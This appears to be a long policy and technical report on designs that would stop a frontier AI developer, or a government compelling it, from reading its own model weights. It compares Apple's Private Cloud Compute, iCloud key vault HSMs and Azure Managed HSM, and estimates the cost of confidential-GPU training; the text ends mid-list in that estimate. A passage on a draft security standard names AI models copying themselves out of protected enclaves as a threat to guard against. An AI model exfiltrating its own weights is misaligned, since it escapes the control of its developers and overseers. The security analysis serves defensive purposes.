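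In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand to Apple. The Financial Times reported in October that the UK had issued a new order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the later demand as covering only UK users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026.

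That judgment, published on 19 November 2026, was the first official confirmation that Apple had received a notice. The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear the case in the first half of 2027. The full text is still secret. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) infers from the judgment that the notice requires Apple to at least keep its access to users' data in decrypted form.

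A government spokesperson quoted by Martin similarly said that the notice simply requires Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. A government that wanted to prevent a no-access design could issue this kind of order to an AI developer before the design was finished, requiring the developer to keep its ability to read its weights.

It isn't clear that the UK could use section 253 this way. The power applies to "relevant operators", mainly telecommunications companies, and it exists to support warrants for communications and related data. An AI company that runs a chat service might count as an operator, but no public case has tested whether a notice could cover its weights.

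The compromise that the UK seems to have tried with Apple, a notice covering only British users' files, would also be hard to repeat with model weights. British and American users have different files, but a model has one set of weights for every country. If the UK obtained an American company's weights, it would have the same model that Americans use, and the US government would probably object more strongly than it did over iCloud.

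How much a redesign order achieves depends on who can change the existing system.

| Design | Hand over a key | Use an emergency procedure | Approve a program or machine | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can open the backups | Yields the weights | Yields the weights | Yields the weights | Unnecessary |
| Keys stay in HSMs, and the developer alone approves changes | Nothing to hand over | Yields nothing if no override exists | Yields the weights | Yields existing and future models |
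| Keys stay in HSMs, and outsiders must also approve changes | Nothing to hand over | Yields nothing if no override exists | Fails unless the outsiders agree or a government can compel them | Yields future models only |

Removing the recovery key achieves little by itself if the developer keeps sole signing authority. Outside approvers help more, especially if some live in other countries, but they can't protect a model that the developer hasn't trained yet. If a developer starts a new frontier model every six months, a government that orders a redesign may need to wait only about that long before it can demand readable weights.

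### What governments have demanded from AI developers

The US Department of Defense has openly threatened to use compulsory powers against a frontier developer. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to allow these uses.

Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon might penalise Anthropic either by ending its business with the company and declaring it a "supply chain risk", or by invoking the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials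 threatened to invoke the Act to use the software even if the company didn't agree.

Rozenshtein explains that the Act's force depends on exactly what the government demands:

- **Priority access.** The government can move ahead of other customers for a product that the company already sells. This power is well established.
- **Use without the contract's limits.** The government could describe this as the same model on different terms. Anthropic could describe it as a product it sells to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government.
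- **Retraining without safeguards.** A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it isn't clear that the Act lets the government demand one. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

An order for a copy of the weights would raise the same question about new products. By default, companies may reject a priority order for an item they don't supply, and Anthropic sells the use of Claude rather than copies of it. The government could answer that the file already exists, and that the Act also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities". A government that wanted the safeguards removed would find a copy especially valuable, because it could retrain the model itself and wouldn't have to persuade a court that Anthropic must do it.

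The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*), with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). There is no public sign that the government ever issued an order to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

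Other measures have restricted who may use new models. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the government (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

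By October the administration had an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system. That month Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, The Information reported in *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

A developer with a no-access design could have obeyed all of these demands, because it can run, restrict, retrain or stop a model without anyone reading the weights. Such a design would therefore not have given Anthropic a technical reason to refuse what the Pentagon wanted in February.

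No government is publicly known to have ordered a frontier developer to hand over its weights. But such an order could stay secret for a long time. In the Apple case, British officials refused to confirm the notice for almost two years. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that the UK had let Apple discuss the matter with the US attorney general and vice president but barred it from giving Congress further details.

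### Could one recovery system serve both the developer and the government?

Developers need a way to recover their weights, so a government might propose that they build one system for both recovery and government access. The US government made a similar proposal in the 1990s, when it wanted users of encryption to leave spare keys with approved agents. Supporters of the proposal argued that businesses needed spare keys anyway.

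Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists rejected the argument in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They compared the government's requirements with what businesses needed and found little overlap. A frontier AI developer differs from the businesses they had in mind.

| | Government's requirement in 1997 | Ordinary business in 1997 | Frontier AI developer |
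|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within two hours, day or night | Seldom urgent | Within minutes, day or night |
| Data | Stored files and live communications | Stored files that it can't reproduce | Checkpoints |
| Notice | The key's owner must not know | No need for secrecy | No need for secrecy |
| Control | An agent separate from the users | A few people who know one another | An automatic policy |
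| Scale | Every user of encryption | One business | One company with a few sites |

Few businesses in 1997 needed to recover a key at night or at short notice, but AI developers do. Abelson and colleagues considered the government's two-hour deadline too short for careful checks. Even that deadline would be far too slow for a developer. If each restart had to wait two hours for its key, a training run that fails as often as Llama 3's did would spend 39% of its time waiting, and a run that failed every half hour would spend 80%.

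Their warnings about scale mostly don't apply either. They pictured a system that would serve more than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies and hold hundreds of billions of keys. There are only a few frontier developers, and Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days of training. A government that wanted access to weights could manage with a small number of keys and authorised officials.

The difference over secrecy remains, but in another form. In 1997 the worry was that an agent would release a key without telling its owner, who would otherwise be the first to notice misuse. A developer knows about an order unless the government goes to a supplier instead, but the rest of its staff, its customers and the public might not. Recovery gives a developer no reason to hide anything from them. It can set its HSMs to release a key to a new program or machine only after that program or machine has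 been published, and restarts will work just as well, but a government that wants a secret copy can't accept that condition.

A restart sends the key only to an approved program on an approved machine, whereas a government that wants its own copy needs the key, or the readable weights, to reach a machine it controls. To provide this, a recovery system would need an extra function for the government, and Abelson and colleagues argued that such additions make encryption less secure for everyone who relies on it. The US government's 1993 system, the Escrowed Encryption Standard, turned out to have several flaws, even though the National Security Agency had designed it.

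Fast recovery still makes a government's task easier in one respect. Abelson and colleagues expected a round-the-clock system for releasing keys to be expensive and difficult to build, but an AI developer has to build one for its own restarts. Once it exists, one false entry in the list of approved machines could give a government the weights within minutes.

A developer might also need to recover a signing key, which businesses in 1997 never needed to do, because a company that loses the key it uses to sign documents can cancel it and create another. In a no-access design, however, the HSMs accept new programs only if they carry particular signatures, so if every signing key were lost, nobody could approve a program for the next generation of hardware. The policy should therefore name several signers in advance and set how many of them must agree to appoint a replacement. That procedure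 needs as much protection as the list of machines, because a government could try to have itself appointed.

### The case for lawful access

The UK government defends its notice by arguing that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. The spokesperson quoted by Martin added that matters of public safety should be decided by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

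This argument is in some ways stronger for weights than for private messages. A copy of the weights doesn't give a government the messages that users have sent to the model, and the public has an interest in a technology that could help someone attack computer networks. A government might want the weights to find out why a model caused a serious accident, to look for dangerous behaviour that the developer denies, or to keep an important service running after the developer goes bankrupt. A developer that makes access impossible is deciding in advance that no court will have a good enough reason to order it.

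In most of these cases, though, the government needs to use the model but doesn't need to own a copy. Investigators could question the model directly. They could also write a program to examine its internal calculations, and the developer could run that program inside a TEE once reviewers had checked that it didn't export the weights. After a bankruptcy, a court could transfer control of the release policy to another company. For secret military work, the government could run the model in its own building on approved machines, so that the developer never saw the questions.

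Under this approach, as in debugging, each unforeseen question might need a new approved program. If the developer is under suspicion, investigators won't want to depend on its staff to run the tests. A government with the machines in its own building could also try to extract the weights from the chips. These problems don't always make a readable copy necessary. But a law that relied only on running the model would have to set deadlines for approving investigators' programs and let someone other than the developer approve them.

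An order to run the model also carries a risk of government misuse, because the government could use the model for mass surveillance without copying the weights. But the developer would know that the model was running, unless it had given up that knowledge for secret work, and a court could later order the use to stop. If the government had a copy, it could keep using and retraining the model after losing in court, and thieves could steal the copy.

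Rozenshtein notes that refusing an order under the Defense Production Act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do this within days. If the HSMs released a key as soon as the developer approved a new machine, the government could have the weights before the hearing. RAND's 24-hour wait for code changes might also be too short. If the HSMs enforced a 14-day wait for both new programs and new machines, the court would probably have time to rule first.

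## Which existing systems lock out their own operators, and what do they give up?

A few companies already run services whose contents their own staff can't read. Apple has AI servers that hide users' requests from its administrators, and a vault for password backups whose firmware nobody can change. Microsoft rents out hardware security modules (HSMs) and says its staff can't access the keys inside. Neither company built these systems to protect a model from its developer, but both had to decide what happens when a machine fails, how engineers find faults and who can change the software.

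### How Private Cloud Compute keeps Apple's staff out

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. A server has to decrypt each request to answer it, so the request is briefly readable on a machine that Apple runs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why this is risky in an ordinary cloud service. During an outage, administrators typically log in through a remote shell with broad privileges, and what they do there is very hard to limit. One of them might accidentally copy users' data while backing up a failing server.

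PCC handles a request in four steps:

1. The user's device receives a short list of available servers and checks their attestations. It accepts only servers running software that appears in a public log.
2. The device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The equipment that passes it along has no key.
3. One server decrypts the request. Its private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that can't export or duplicate the key.
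4. The server sends its answer and deletes the request.

A PCC server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add to that code while the machine is running. Apple left out remote shells and interactive debuggers, and engineers can't switch on the developer mode that other Apple devices have. PCC therefore has no break-glass procedure for emergency access. If a server misbehaves, the engineer on duty can restart it or take it out of service, but can't log in to examine it.

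Apple also prepared for attackers who can open a server and read data from the chips. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and an outside observer monitors the later checks in the data centre. Each user's device also encrypts its request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. Apple's equipment selects those servers without information that identifies the user. Someone who breaks into one server can therefore read only a small share of all requests and can't steer a chosen person's requests to it.

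Spreading requests across servers like this does not protect model weights. The servers all run the same model, so an attacker needs to break into only one of them, or the few that together hold one copy.

### Data that nobody needs afterwards

A PCC server encrypts its data disk with random keys that it replaces at every reboot and never saves, so rebooting makes everything on that disk permanently unreadable. If a server crashes while summarising an email, the user loses a few seconds and can ask again, because the email is still on their device. Apple therefore doesn't need a backup of the request or a recovery key.

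The model has to survive the reboot, and a new or repaired server needs a copy from elsewhere. Apple protects the model files on each server against tampering, as it does the operating system, but it presumably also keeps master copies of the weights outside PCC, where it can restore them by ordinary means. Apple's privacy promises cover users' data and don't rule out staff access to those copies. Apple keeps its normal control over data that has to last, even though PCC locks it out of disposable data.

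Apple's PCC now has to keep some data for longer than a single request. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured a 2026 contents page for the PCC security guide. The page lists an agent that carries on conversations over a persistent connection, with "bounded cross-request state". A user could therefore lose a whole conversation if a server fails. Most people would accept that small loss in exchange for privacy, but a developer wouldn't accept losing a three-month training run.

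### Finding faults from a fixed list of measurements

PCC has no general-purpose log. Engineers receive only measurements and messages whose format Apple specified and reviewed in advance. Apple has published the source code of the program that filters these messages before they leave a server, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

For deeper investigation, Apple provides a version of the server software that runs on a Mac. Researchers can modify it, attach a debugger and send requests to demonstration models. Apple's engineers can presumably reproduce many faults this way. NVIDIA's development mode follows a similar principle.

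The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design in 2024, working only from Apple's announcement. Trail of Bits' *PCC* praised the design as far better than many existing ones. It also warned that such thin logs might make the service less reliable and might keep Apple from noticing *distribution drift*, in which users' requests gradually stop resembling the data the model learned from. If people started asking for summaries of a new kind of document that the model handles badly, response times and error counts would look normal while the answers got worse.

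A developer that hid only its weights would mostly avoid this problem. It could still measure drift from users' questions and the model's answers, as far as its privacy rules allowed it to collect them. It could no longer see the numbers inside the model, but drift detection seldom requires them.

Trail of Bits raised a more basic objection to training models on PCC. A trained model's weights retain information from its training data, so an operator can't truthfully promise that a training system keeps nothing. The firm said Apple needed to clarify whether it would ever train models this way. Developers train a model in order to keep the weights, so they can't use a system that deletes everything at reboot.

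### Apple can still change the software

Apple signs every release of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and could sign one that copies users' requests. The main safeguard is that users' devices reject any release whose fingerprint isn't in a public log, so Apple couldn't use a dishonest release without logging it publicly. Apple's five core requirements for PCC address attackers and Apple's own staff but don't mention court orders. A government that wanted users' requests would probably start with Apple's power to sign releases.

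Trail of Bits thinks attestation gives users only limited guarantees here, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple makes the chip, certifies that it is genuine and signs the program. A user's device can check that the signatures are valid, but they all come from Apple.

The log also doesn't let outsiders inspect a release right away. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or once a newer version is available if that comes sooner. Until then, outsiders may have only a fingerprint, which shows that a release exists but not what it does. If a dishonest release ran for a month before anyone could examine it, Apple could expose that month's requests, but a dishonest release with access to model weights could copy all of them in the first hour. A log for weights would therefore have to contain the full program before any server could run it, which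 a 14-day wait before key release would achieve.

Inspection has practical limits too. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that its builds aren't reproducible, so researchers can't check the finished program against the source.

The team therefore reverse-engineered the PCC software on Macs and an iPhone, and tested how Apple's servers treat the tokens that authorise requests. Each device has a long-lived token that shows it is eligible to use PCC without revealing whose device it is. The device exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens and uses one for each request.

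| Check | What Apple has published | What the servers did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the one-time token new? | The name implies a single use | Accepted the same token two to five times |
| Do the two tokens belong together? | Documentation says the system checks | Accepted tokens from two different Macs |
| Is the long-lived token's signature valid? | Source code contains the check | Accepted a signature overwritten with zeros |

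None of these gaps exposed the contents of anyone's request, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. Dittmar and colleagues also confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol and that the model's answers didn't depend on earlier requests.

The code for the missing signature check exists, but apparently nobody had switched it on. A no-access design could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer published a gatekeeper program that limits how much data can leave the protected memory, but a separate settings file could turn the limit off. Reviewers could approve every line of the program and still miss the leak, so the attestation would have to cover the settings as well as the code.

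### Running Private Cloud Compute in Google's buildings

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending PCC to NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Google had worked with Apple on the models. The new servers handle the most demanding jobs, including tasks in which the AI uses other software. Apple kept its original five requirements but had to meet them on other companies' hardware, in data centers it didn't run.

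Apple described another precaution that matters for weights. It subjects the software that runs the physical machine underneath a protected virtual machine to the same public inspection and the same ban on privileged access as everything else. Confidential computing is supposed to make this software harmless, but a privileged program there might still work out secrets from side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses.

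The other precaution is to hold the attested keys in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input. The programs that read users' requests and run the model are large and exposed, so they are much more likely to have a bug than the separate machine is. That machine resembles the gatekeeper proposed for training. Apple's version suggests that the separation is practical for answering requests at large scale, though not necessarily for training.

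Apple also said that the new servers would gain the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview period. That is tolerable for a service that handles disposable data, since a weakness in June exposes only June's requests. A developer couldn't phase in protection for weights as safely, because anyone who copied a model in the first week would still have it after the last safeguard was in place.

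### A vault whose firmware nobody can change

iCloud Keychain stores a user's passwords and keeps them in step across their devices. People who lose all their devices need a way to get the passwords back, so Apple keeps an encrypted recovery record for each user. Groups of HSMs guard the keys to these records.

Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes the recovery procedure. The user signs in, answers a text message and enters a security code, which Apple never receives. Each HSM in the group independently checks that the user hasn't made too many attempts. If a majority agree, the group unlocks the record and sends it to the user's new device.

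The limit is ten attempts. After several failures, the user has to call Apple Support for permission to continue. Support staff can't raise the limit, and after the tenth failure the HSMs destroy the record. If the code is six random digits, a thief with ten guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Without the limit, a computer could try all million codes very quickly.

The people who run a vault like this can normally change its firmware, and new firmware could remove the limit. Apple prevented this by destroying the administrative cards that authorise changes, reportedly in a blender (CircleID, 2016). Any attempt to alter the firmware or reach the private key now makes the HSMs delete the key.

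CircleID also described what would have happened if Apple had kept two copies, one in the safe of its chief executive, Tim Cook, and one in the safe of James Comey, then director of the FBI. With the cards intact, the same machines could have become a system for government access. Outsiders have to take Apple's word that it made no extra copies before blending the cards.

Because Apple locked itself out of its HSMs, it can't fix firmware bugs on the existing ones. If a group of HSMs deletes its key, every recovery record the group protects is lost.

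This is tolerable because the recovery record is only a backup of data that users also keep on their own devices. Apple notifies the affected users, and they can enrol again from a device that still has their passwords. Only users with no working device at that moment lose everything.

The frozen firmware also protects only what is already in the vault. Apple writes the software on users' devices, so it could in principle build a second vault with weaker rules and have devices enrol there. A government that ordered this would get access to records sent to the new vault, but not to those of someone who had already lost their devices and never enrolled again.

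### Azure's recovery quorum

Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM service stores encryption keys for other companies. Microsoft has to patch the servers and replace broken parts, but it promises customers that its staff can't use their keys. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* explains how the service combines hardware security modules (HSMs) with trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that Microsoft can maintain the servers without letting its staff use the keys.

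Each customer gets three copies of the service on servers in separate racks. On each server, a program inside a TEE controls access to the customer's part of the HSM, using credentials that no person knows. If a server fails:

1. Microsoft's management software finds a healthy server and starts the same program in a new TEE.
2. The new program and a surviving one check each other's attestations.
3. The survivor sends the necessary secrets over an encrypted connection.
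4. The new program saves them under a key unique to its own processor.

No person approves anything or sees a key. Microsoft already sells this as a routine service, and a training run could use essentially the same method to give its key to a replacement machine after a crash. But the service involves only three servers exchanging a few keys, which is a much smaller job than a training run with tens of thousands of GPUs.

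If all three servers are lost, however, the keys to their disks are lost with their processors. The customer then needs what Microsoft calls the *security domain*, an encrypted file with the credentials for rebuilding the service. Before first using the service, the customer must create at least three key pairs, choose how many of the private keys will be needed to open the file, and download the file. Rebuilding a lost HSM requires the file, enough of the private keys and the latest full backup.

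Microsoft warns in its setup instructions that losing the security domain "can result in permanent loss of access". The danger is greatest when the servers are destroyed too. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a disaster destroys all three servers, and that the customer uses 3-of-5 custody, which has the 0.12% chance of loss calculated earlier. If the two events are independent, the chance of both in the same year is about one in a million. Customers can lower that chance further by keeping three more copies of the service in a second region.

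Microsoft could give the FBI the BitLocker keys that users had stored with it, but it has made sure that it doesn't hold the keys in its HSM service. When it announced a newer feature of that service, Microsoft said that it can't decrypt a customer's keys or recover the HSMs without the customer's file, and that no Microsoft operator can act alone.

The customer is not locked out, however. If some of the private keys go missing while the HSMs still work, an administrator on the customer's side can download the security domain again and protect it with a new set of keys. This is a sensible remedy for a lost smart card, but it also lets one administrator choose keys that are all under their own control. Microsoft calls the role highly privileged and recommends alerts whenever someone uses this function. It also warns that someone who stole the security domain could set up their own HSM and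 use the key backups to decrypt data.

A developer that kept the keys to its weights in Managed HSM could try to lock itself out, as Apple did, by downloading the security domain and destroying all the private keys that open it. Nobody could then use that copy, but any administrator could request another. The developer would also have to eliminate the administrator role, and Microsoft doesn't describe a way to do that.

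Microsoft also keeps some power, because the team that runs Managed HSM controls the key that signs its software, and each copy of the service trusts other programs with the same signature. A malicious release could probably bypass the customer's access rules and use the HSM to decrypt anything. Microsoft prevents its other teams from signing code with this key, which limits who could use this access path but doesn't remove it.

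### The three systems compared

| | Private Cloud Compute | iCloud key vault | Azure Managed HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Users' requests, usually for seconds | Recovery records for passwords, for years | Customers' keys, for years |
| If one machine dies | The user asks again | The remaining HSMs can still form a majority | A surviving copy passes its secrets to a replacement |
| If every machine dies | There is no user data to restore | Users enrol again from their devices | The customer's quorum rebuilds the service, or the keys are lost |
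| How engineers find faults | Preset measurements, and debugging on a separate copy | Presumably by testing from outside | Management software outside the TEEs detects failed servers |
| Who can change the software | Apple, with a public log | Nobody | Microsoft's Managed HSM team |
| What the operator gives up | Detailed logs and repairs on a live server | Fixing bugs in the firmware | Rescuing a customer who loses the recovery file |

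Of the three systems, the vault has the simplest job, and only its operator gave up the ability to change the software. The vault counts attempts, checks a code and unlocks a record, and those rules needn't change for years. Apple's PCC runs AI models, which is far more complicated, and Apple kept the power to update it. Three systems are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that freezing the small program that holds the keys is more realistic than freezing the training code.

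### Would any of these designs work for weights?

None of these systems gives its operator a recovery key. PCC doesn't need one because it keeps no user data that has to last. The key vault and Managed HSM do hold lasting data, but they leave recovery to the users or customers who own it. If the owners can't recover the data, it is permanently lost.

A developer can't copy PCC's design, because model weights have to outlast the machines they run on. Extra HSMs and automatic repair make a total loss less likely, but the developer still has to decide whether to let someone outside the company restore the key if every machine that holds it fails, or accept that the weights would be lost.

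Apple and Microsoft can leave recovery to their customers because the customers own the data and want it back. A frontier developer is its own customer, so if it gives the recovery quorum to its executives, it has the same access path as any Managed HSM customer. To lock itself out, it would need outside holders, such as a university, an auditor and a foreign standards body. These holders would gain nothing from the model's survival and might neglect their shares, so they would have to be paid and tested regularly.

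The outsiders would also become targets. If their shares could rebuild the key, a government that compelled enough of them and obtained the encrypted file could read the weights without the developer's help. The shares should therefore only authorise a surviving HSM to transfer the key to a new one that follows the same rules. But then the outsiders can't help if no HSM survives.

A service with millions of users can accept permanent loss more easily than a developer with one valuable model can. A user who fails ten times to open their recovery record loses their own set of passwords, but if the last HSM holding a developer's key fails, everyone may lose a model that cost a billion dollars to train.

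Apple's tamper response would add another danger, because HSMs that delete their key when someone interferes with them are easy to sabotage. A hostile government that couldn't steal a model could destroy it by tampering with every group of HSMs. The developer would need several groups in different countries, and ideally the rescue function described earlier for running copies of the model.

A developer that accepted these risks would also have to change one feature of Apple's vault, because completely frozen firmware, like a fixed list of machines, would never accept new hardware. The firmware could instead contain a permanent rule for adding machines to the list. For example, the rule could require four of seven named outsiders to sign each addition, which would take effect only after 14 days in a public log. The developer could then destroy its administrative cards and still move the model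 to new hardware.

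## How much would a no-access design slow a frontier developer?

No frontier developer has published how much time or money it would lose by running without access to its own weights, so an estimate has to combine separate measurements with assumptions. On the assumptions used below, a training run planned for 100 days would take about 129. Slower GPUs would account for 25 of the 29 extra days. A finished model would cost about 5% more to serve. The training figure could be much too low, because nobody appears to have published a test of confidential training across many machines.

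### Three designs

| | Ordinary encryption | Outside approval | No recovery path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can obtain readable weights | Staff, with a recovery key or a break-glass procedure | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can approve a new machine or gatekeeper | The developer | Several outsiders, after 14 days in a public log | Nobody |
| What happens if every HSM fails | Staff use the recovery key | Outsiders restore the key to a new HSM | The weights are lost |

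Ordinary encryption is the baseline and isn't a no-access design. The other two both need TEEs and the gatekeeper, the small program that holds the keys and limits what leaves the protected memory.

Outside approval is a form of quorum custody. Each outside holder keeps a share of the key inside a tamper-resistant device that sends the share only to an HSM with the same release policy, so a government can't get the key by compelling enough holders. The holders could restore the key for a developer that had lost all its HSMs, but they couldn't decrypt anything themselves.

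### The nearest published specification

The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026, comes closest to specifying such a system. It allows the weights of the most sensitive models to be read only inside *weight enclaves*, isolated networks that each occupy a single building.

- Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.
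- Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. At least one must hold the highest of five clearance levels.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.
- Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

The draft is meant to stop foreign intelligence services, dishonest employees and AI models that try to copy themselves out. Two authorised people could still take a model out on an encrypted disk, and their employer could instruct them to do so. The draft is therefore a very strict version of ordinary encryption in the comparison above.

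The limit on outgoing data would make it hard to train one model at several sites. Suppose a developer sets the limit at about 16 kilobytes per second, so that a trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight (500 gigabytes) would take a year to leave. Sites that train together have to exchange gradients, and one full set for this model, at 16 bits per gradient, is 2 terabytes, which would take four years to send.

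Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across multiple sites may be infeasible under their rules. They speculate that sites could, for example, exchange gradients once a day on physical media. They leave open the underlying question of whether any long-distance network link can withstand a top-priority attack by a powerful state.

A developer that mainly wanted to be unable to comply with an order to hand over its weights could use a less strict design. Gatekeepers at two sites could encrypt the gradients and exchange them over an ordinary link, and nobody at either site would have the key.

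### How much slower are confidential GPUs?

Confidential mode hardly slows arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that large multiplications on NVIDIA's B300 GPU ran at 99.8% of their normal speed. The delays occur when data or commands travel between the CPU and the GPU, or between GPUs.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) compared the same training jobs with confidential mode on and off. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services on confidential hardware, published the results in June 2026. The tests used machines with eight GPUs, Intel's TDX protection and NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel training software. Each result comes from one run per setting, typically measured over 80 to 100 steps.

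Another company in this market, Confidential.ai, ran similar tests on eight B200 GPUs. It kept the machine and disks the same and changed only the confidential-computing settings (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

| Source | GPUs | Training task | Throughput lost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% | 22% |
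| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, small added set of weights | 32% | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, small added set of weights | 30% | 42% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Dense 41B model, 16-bit numbers | 12% | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Dense 41B model, 8-bit numbers | 19% | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43B | 10% | 11% |

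Tinfoil's tests adapted finished models rather than training new ones. Training only a small added set of weights involves less arithmetic per step, so the fixed overhead of confidential mode takes up a larger share of the time. A frontier training run updates all the weights, so it is probably closer to the rows with losses of 10% to 21%.

#### Why the inference figures vary so much

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that confidential mode cut inference throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. The test ran Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, on an HGX B300 system with Intel TDX, under loads of 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. It used a version of the SGLang serving software that NVIDIA had helped adapt to confidential mode. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and its headline figure of 98% of normal performance is closer to the best of these results than to the worst.

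Tinfoil found that confidential mode increased the time per token by 1% to 118%, depending mainly on the software. The worst case was a single short request to the Kimi K2.6 model on eight B300s, using vLLM serving software that had not been changed for confidential mode.

Asad and Grunseid show why software makes such a difference. Each command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Their simple imitation of a language model needed about 181 commands per token.

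1. When the processor sent the commands one at a time, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long.
2. When the GPU recorded the whole sequence in advance and replayed it on a single command, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

With this technique and other software changes, Asad and Grunseid lost only about 1.5% to 3% of throughput when serving a large model on four or eight GPUs. Without the changes, a single GPU lost 35% to 39%.

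All three companies benefit if customers think confidential computing is fast. Tinfoil's training results show a slowdown despite that incentive, which makes them more persuasive than results showing almost none would be.

#### Academic measurements

Academic researchers have reported larger slowdowns, but under conditions that differ from a frontier developer's. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested one H100 that had to keep swapping models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because encryption slowed the loading of each model. A developer that keeps one model on each machine rarely pays this cost. (IBM, which also sells cloud services, employed some of the researchers.)

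Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that confidential training on four GPUs took, on average, 8.68 times as long as ordinary training. The largest model, GPT2-XL, took 41.6 times as long, but grouping the data into larger transfers cut that to about three times. NVIDIA hadn't yet released the software for confidential training on several GPUs, so the team imitated it with its own encryption programs.

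Those figures now look much too pessimistic for a single machine. Verma and Drean explain that H100-generation GPUs don't encrypt the links between them in confidential mode, and that the newer Blackwell GPUs do, while keeping 89% of the links' normal bandwidth for large transfers.

Lee and colleagues' warning about larger clusters still matters. Beyond eight GPUs, data usually has to travel between machines, and each machine's main processor has to encrypt it. Asad and Grunseid confirm that confidential mode blocks the usual shortcut, in which a network card reads GPU memory directly, but they didn't measure the effect.

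This rough estimate of the slowdown assumes that each GPU normally has a 400-gigabit network connection, which carries 50 gigabytes per second. The encrypted route through the processor carries about 10, so transfers would take five times as long. If transfers previously took a fifth of each training step and couldn't overlap with arithmetic, the step would become 80% longer. If they overlapped perfectly, the slowdown could be close to zero. Real training falls between these two cases.

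### A bill for a 100-day training run

Suppose a developer plans to train a trillion-weight model on 100,000 GPUs for 100 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $480 million and each extra day costs $4.8 million. The estimate includes five costs:

- **Slower computation.** Confidential mode cuts throughput by 20%, so the run takes 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as long.
- **Restart delay.** The run fails every half hour, or 4,800 times. Each restart takes 20 seconds longer, about half for delivering keys and half for loading the checkpoint through the slower encrypted connection.
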